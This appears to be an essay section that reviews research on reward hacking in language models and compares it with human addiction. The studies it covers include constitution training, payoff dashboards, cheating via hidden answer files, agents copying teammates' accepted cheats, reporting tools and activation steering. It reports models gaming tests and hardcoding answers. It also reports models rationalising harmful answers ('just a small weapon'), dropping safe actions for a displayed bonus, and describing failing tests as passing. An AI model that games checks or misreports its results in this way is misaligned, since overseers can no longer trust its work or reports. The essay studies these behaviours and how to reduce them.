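Turner and Byrnes argue that people who already care about other things will avoid a reward that would change them. Developers can try to give a model similar concerns by training it to follow a set of principles before rewarding it for tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well a model keeps to such principles when later training rewards breaking them.

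Researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, on a short constitution that told it to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. They then trained it on coding exercises in which cheating earned reward, and tested it on programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the coding exercises raised the cheating rate of the original model, without the constitution training, from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during the coding exercises did not reduce the cheating.

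A related experiment suggests how a model's behaviour can change while its rules stay in place. The researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through training, the models with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same. The models with the constitution argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers.

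Some of the protection lasted. On written tasks unlike the coding exercises, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model. The rule against gaming evaluations may also have been weak in programming from the start, because on one set of coding problems these models cheated about as often as the original even before training rewarded cheating. A larger model trained more thoroughly in its principles might resist for longer.

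## Do cues, first use and company affect AI systems as they affect people?

Visible payoffs, earlier cheating and seeing others cheat can all make language models more likely to cheat, much as cues, first use and company affect drug use in people. In one experiment, 94% of AI agents broke a rule after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But most of these experiments involve no training, so no reward reinforces the cheating, and the model is responding to what it has just read. The resemblance to addiction is therefore mostly that similar circumstances go with similar behaviour, though for different reasons.

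### Payoffs in view

Many working AI agents can see something like a score, such as an account balance or a dashboard of sales targets. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) examined what models learn when they can see such a display during training. They used MoneyWorld, an artificial set of money tasks unrelated to safety.

Models trained with the display neglected the real task to pursue whatever payoff it showed, even in kinds of task they had not trained on. When Che and Wu changed which action the display rewarded, these models switched to that action. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest.

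The habit also overrode safe behaviour. The trained model normally chose the safe action every time, but it switched to an unsafe one whenever the dashboard showed a payoff for it. When the researchers hid the dashboard, the model went back to the safe action. This held for models of several sizes and families. A model like this, processing a medical referral, would skip the doctor's review if its dashboard showed a bonus for doing so, and would ask for the review otherwise.

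The closest human case to hiding a dashboard from a model is the soldiers' return from Vietnam, when heroin use fell as the cheap drug and its cues disappeared. Hiding the dashboard changes the model's surroundings but not its weights, so the habit would probably return if the model could see the dashboard again.

Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to a shared mechanism, because in both cases a history of reward gives a signal control over later behaviour. But a drug cue can set off a craving when no drug is available, whereas the dashboard shows which action earns the reward, so the model may simply be using it as information. Researchers could test this by displaying a reward after giving the model good evidence that it is worthless. If the model still abandoned the safe action, its behaviour would look more like that of the mice that kept pressing a lever after the laser had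 been switched off.

Che and Wu conclude that models learn this greed when training rewards them for following the display. This is compatible with Turner's claim that reward doesn't guarantee reward-seeking, but it identifies a condition under which reward-seeking does develop. Højmark and colleagues tested a late o3 checkpoint that similarly followed its beliefs about its grader, without a display.

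### After the first cheat

About half of the people who try heroin never want to repeat the experience, according to Anthony. Some language models are much more likely to repeat a cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways of cheating in text games and automatically recorded when a model used one. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden five-letter word, they put the answer in a file that the model could find and open. Each model played 20 runs of ten games and remembered the earlier games in the run.

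GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive". But opening the file wins the game and has no unpleasant after-effects, so there was little to discourage repeating it.

Memory may explain the repetition. In one transcript, Gemini recalled that it had used a file in the previous game and checked whether the same approach would work again. Reinforcement can't explain the repetition, because the models' weights didn't change between games.

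Differences between runs could also produce the pattern. Suppose that in 10 of the 20 runs a model opens the file in 90% of games, and in the other 10 it never does. The overall rate is 45%, but the rate after a first cheat is 90%, even though no cheat caused another, because only the runs with frequent cheating contain a first cheat. Roth and colleagues did not repeat the runs with the memory cleared between games, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

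*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to doing so. Vaid gave agents, each a separate session of a language model with tools, programming problems in which one test was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, and the instructions forbade writing code to fit it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated anyway. When Vaid showed agents a successful cheat and presented it as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 cheated, so a false record of having cheated was enough to lead most of them to cheat. When Vaid presented the same code as a teammate's, all 84 cheated, so believing that the cheat was their own did not make agents more likely to cheat.

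Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on having the earlier conversation available. A developer can remove that conversation by starting a new one, which is much easier than removing a person's memory of heroin.

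Two other models in the Wordle experiment, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated. But in another test, both cheated in every run when the prompt told them where the answer was, and in none when they had to look for it, so they resemble people who have never come across heroin more than people who have turned it down. The other three models also cheated less as the file became harder to find. Veterans, too, used less heroin when it was more expensive and harder to get, though a model that fails to find a file may never have considered whether the effort was worthwhile.

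### The company of other agents

To test the effect of company, Vaid put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence in the team instructions saying code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated.

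Those figures all come from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models therefore differ greatly in how susceptible they are to company, as people do in how susceptible they are to drugs.

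A teammate's cheat could lead other agents to cheat by showing them how to pass or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. A rejected cheat still gives other agents a working method if it stays visible.

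Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours without any labels. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat. Over the next three rounds, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Neighbours may also have cheated together because they faced the same conditions, so the experiments in which Vaid changed only the record are stronger evidence.

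People often choose friends who share their taste for drugs, but the agents in these experiments didn't choose their neighbours. Agents elsewhere may choose their company in a similar way. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, they shared ideas on an improvised message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. So the agents on the board may have been more inclined to cheat than other agents before they read it.

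None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks, so the cheating looks more like copying an answer than picking up a habit. The agents changed within a round and without any training, whereas Americans who moved to states with heavier opioid use changed over years, by which time their own experience of the drug could have affected them.

Warnings also reduced cheating among these agents, although Gray had doubted that the warnings that keep people off heroin would work on a superintelligent system. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after a warning from one honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat was labelled "accepted", 82% cheated despite a warning.

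The agents' behavior resembles human peer influence in its pattern. Vaid compares the agents with people who break rules after seeing others do so, not with people who take drugs. Models may have learned some conformity from human writing, but that would still be different from a drug acting on a brain.

### A way to report the problem

Rats that could choose sweet water or company took less of a drug. Vaid's agents could also avoid cheating by writing "ABORT" and explaining the problem, but most of those that had seen an accepted cheat did not do so. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave agents a more prominent alternative, a tool for reporting defects to an independent authority. Some agents also received a written policy that prohibited editing tests and hardcoding answers.

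Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty checkers or test data, making 360 attempts under each of four conditions. The table shows how often they cheated.

| | No written policy | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The tool alone cut cheating to about 64% of its original rate, and the policy alone to about 41%. If their effects were independent, the two together would cut the rate from 23.6% to about 6.2% (23.6% × 0.64 × 0.41), which is close to the actual 5.3%. Adding a short instruction against cheating to the prompt, without the tool or the policy, reduced the rate only to 16.9%.

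With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating altogether. The two that didn't were Google's Gemini models, one of which had cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither. The agents solved 52.5% of problems with both measures and 50.6% with neither, so they weren't simply giving up when they reported a defect. But Gomez had left out models that rarely cheated, and nine problems are too few to show how well the tool would work elsewhere.

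The pattern resembles the effect of alternative rewards on drug use, but clinics pay patients for clean urine samples, whereas nobody rewarded the agents for reporting. The tool might have worked because it indicated that developers wanted to hear about defects. Drinkers chose alcohol more often when they had to wait for the money offered instead, so researchers could test the comparison by making reporting slower or more laborious. If the agents then cheated more, that would suggest that reporting and cheating compete.

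### When a task goes badly

People who drink or use drugs are more likely to be dependent if they are depressed, though dependence can also cause depression. In models, researchers can change an internal state directly and see what happens to behaviour. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, had three models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers then calculated

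task badness = average activations for tasks going badly − average activations for tasks going well.

The result is a pattern of activity that the researchers could measure, add or subtract while a model worked. In Qwen3.6-27B, this signal rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible programming task. It stayed nearly level in runs without cheating. But it reached the same strength at some point in most of those runs too, so no particular level triggered cheating.

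On one task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting increasing amounts of the signal reduced this to 83%, 39%, 10% and zero. On another task, adding the signal raised cheating from 41% to 87%. At the level of subtraction that gave 39%, the model still identified the tests as impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer. The largest subtraction worked partly by making the model miss failures, and in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly described failing tests as passing.

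After the model cheated, the signal dropped almost to its level on solvable tasks. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe this as relief and worry that training could strengthen cheating as a way to get it. That would resemble taking a drug to escape withdrawal or low mood. A simpler explanation is that the model now expected the tests to pass, so the task was no longer going badly.

Changing the signal changed Qwen's behaviour, which is evidence that the signal helps cause the behaviour rather than just occurring alongside it. The evidence is weaker for the other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the signal reduced cheating, but adding it had no clear effect. In Gemma-4-31B, changing the signal affected cheating on one task but not on another, where the instructions left it unclear what counted as cheating. The moderate doses in Qwen were about ten times as large as the natural rise, so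 ordinary changes in the signal probably explain only part of ordinary cheating.

Other experiments suggest that failure matters more than threats. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when they had two guesses at the word instead of six. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater pressure. In Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite the finding that people cheat more when they fall short of a goal, which is closer to these results than anything known about craving.

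### Permission to cheat

In inoculation prompting, a line in the training prompt permits cheating, so a model that cheats is not disobeying its developers. Training still makes cheating more likely when that line is present, but the developer later removes the line. Ideally, the model has learned to cheat when it has permission, rather than to ignore what its developers want.

The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes an explanation that MacDiarmid's group at Anthropic suggested. A model has read a great deal of text in which cheating goes along with other bad behaviour, so if it learns to cheat, it may pick up the other behaviour too. Permission breaks that link, because a permitted shortcut is not a sign of bad character. The line giving permission changes what the model learns and need not be there after training, so the blog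 post is too harsh when it objects that a fix which depends on prompting doesn't count as one. But a model that later believes it has permission may well cheat again.

Vaid's results show how easily a model could come to treat cheating as permitted. Vaid measured an internal signal of permission in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that it could cheat. The signal was 0.49 when the model was shown a teammate's accepted cheat and 0.35 when it was shown the same cheat without labels. Permission can therefore make a cheat more likely at the time while limiting what the model learns from it about how to behave elsewhere.

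The closest human comparison is between patients prescribed opioids and soldiers who tried heroin. The patients break no rule by taking the drug, and they become dependent far less often than the soldiers did. But the two groups also differed in age, dose and access to the drug, so the comparison can't show that permission protected the patients. It is uncertain whether AI systems even show a similar pattern.

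### Gambling and clinical labels

Several of these researchers use the language of addiction. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* and measure models against clinical signs of problem gambling. They state that "addiction-like" describes a pattern of behaviour and is not a claim about craving or withdrawal.

Six models each started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so they lost 10% of each bet on average. When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, between 5% and 72% did. In a second betting game, asking the models to set their own profit goals roughly doubled bankruptcies.

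Clinical labels can make such results look more human than they are. One measure of "loss chasing" was how much the bet grew as a share of the remaining money after a loss. If a model bets $10 out of $100, loses, and then bets $10 of the remaining $90, its bet has risen from 10% to about 11% of its money. This counts as loss chasing even though the rules allowed no other bet. With fixed bets, the average rise after a single loss was 10%, compared with 58% when the models chose their bets. Lee and colleagues recognised this problem and therefore interpreted the measure as exposure to risk. A diagnosis of problem gambling also depends on how gambling affects a person's life over months, which a short game cannot measure.

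The comparison can still suggest useful experiments. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses criminology as a source of hypotheses about reward hacking, without claiming that machines are offenders. Lee and colleagues drew on the idea of loss chasing to test whether being able to change its bet after losing affects how a model gambles. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first stake, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake every round. Part of the gap arose because the model usually stopped at its first loss if it could not change the stake, but played about 16 rounds if it could.
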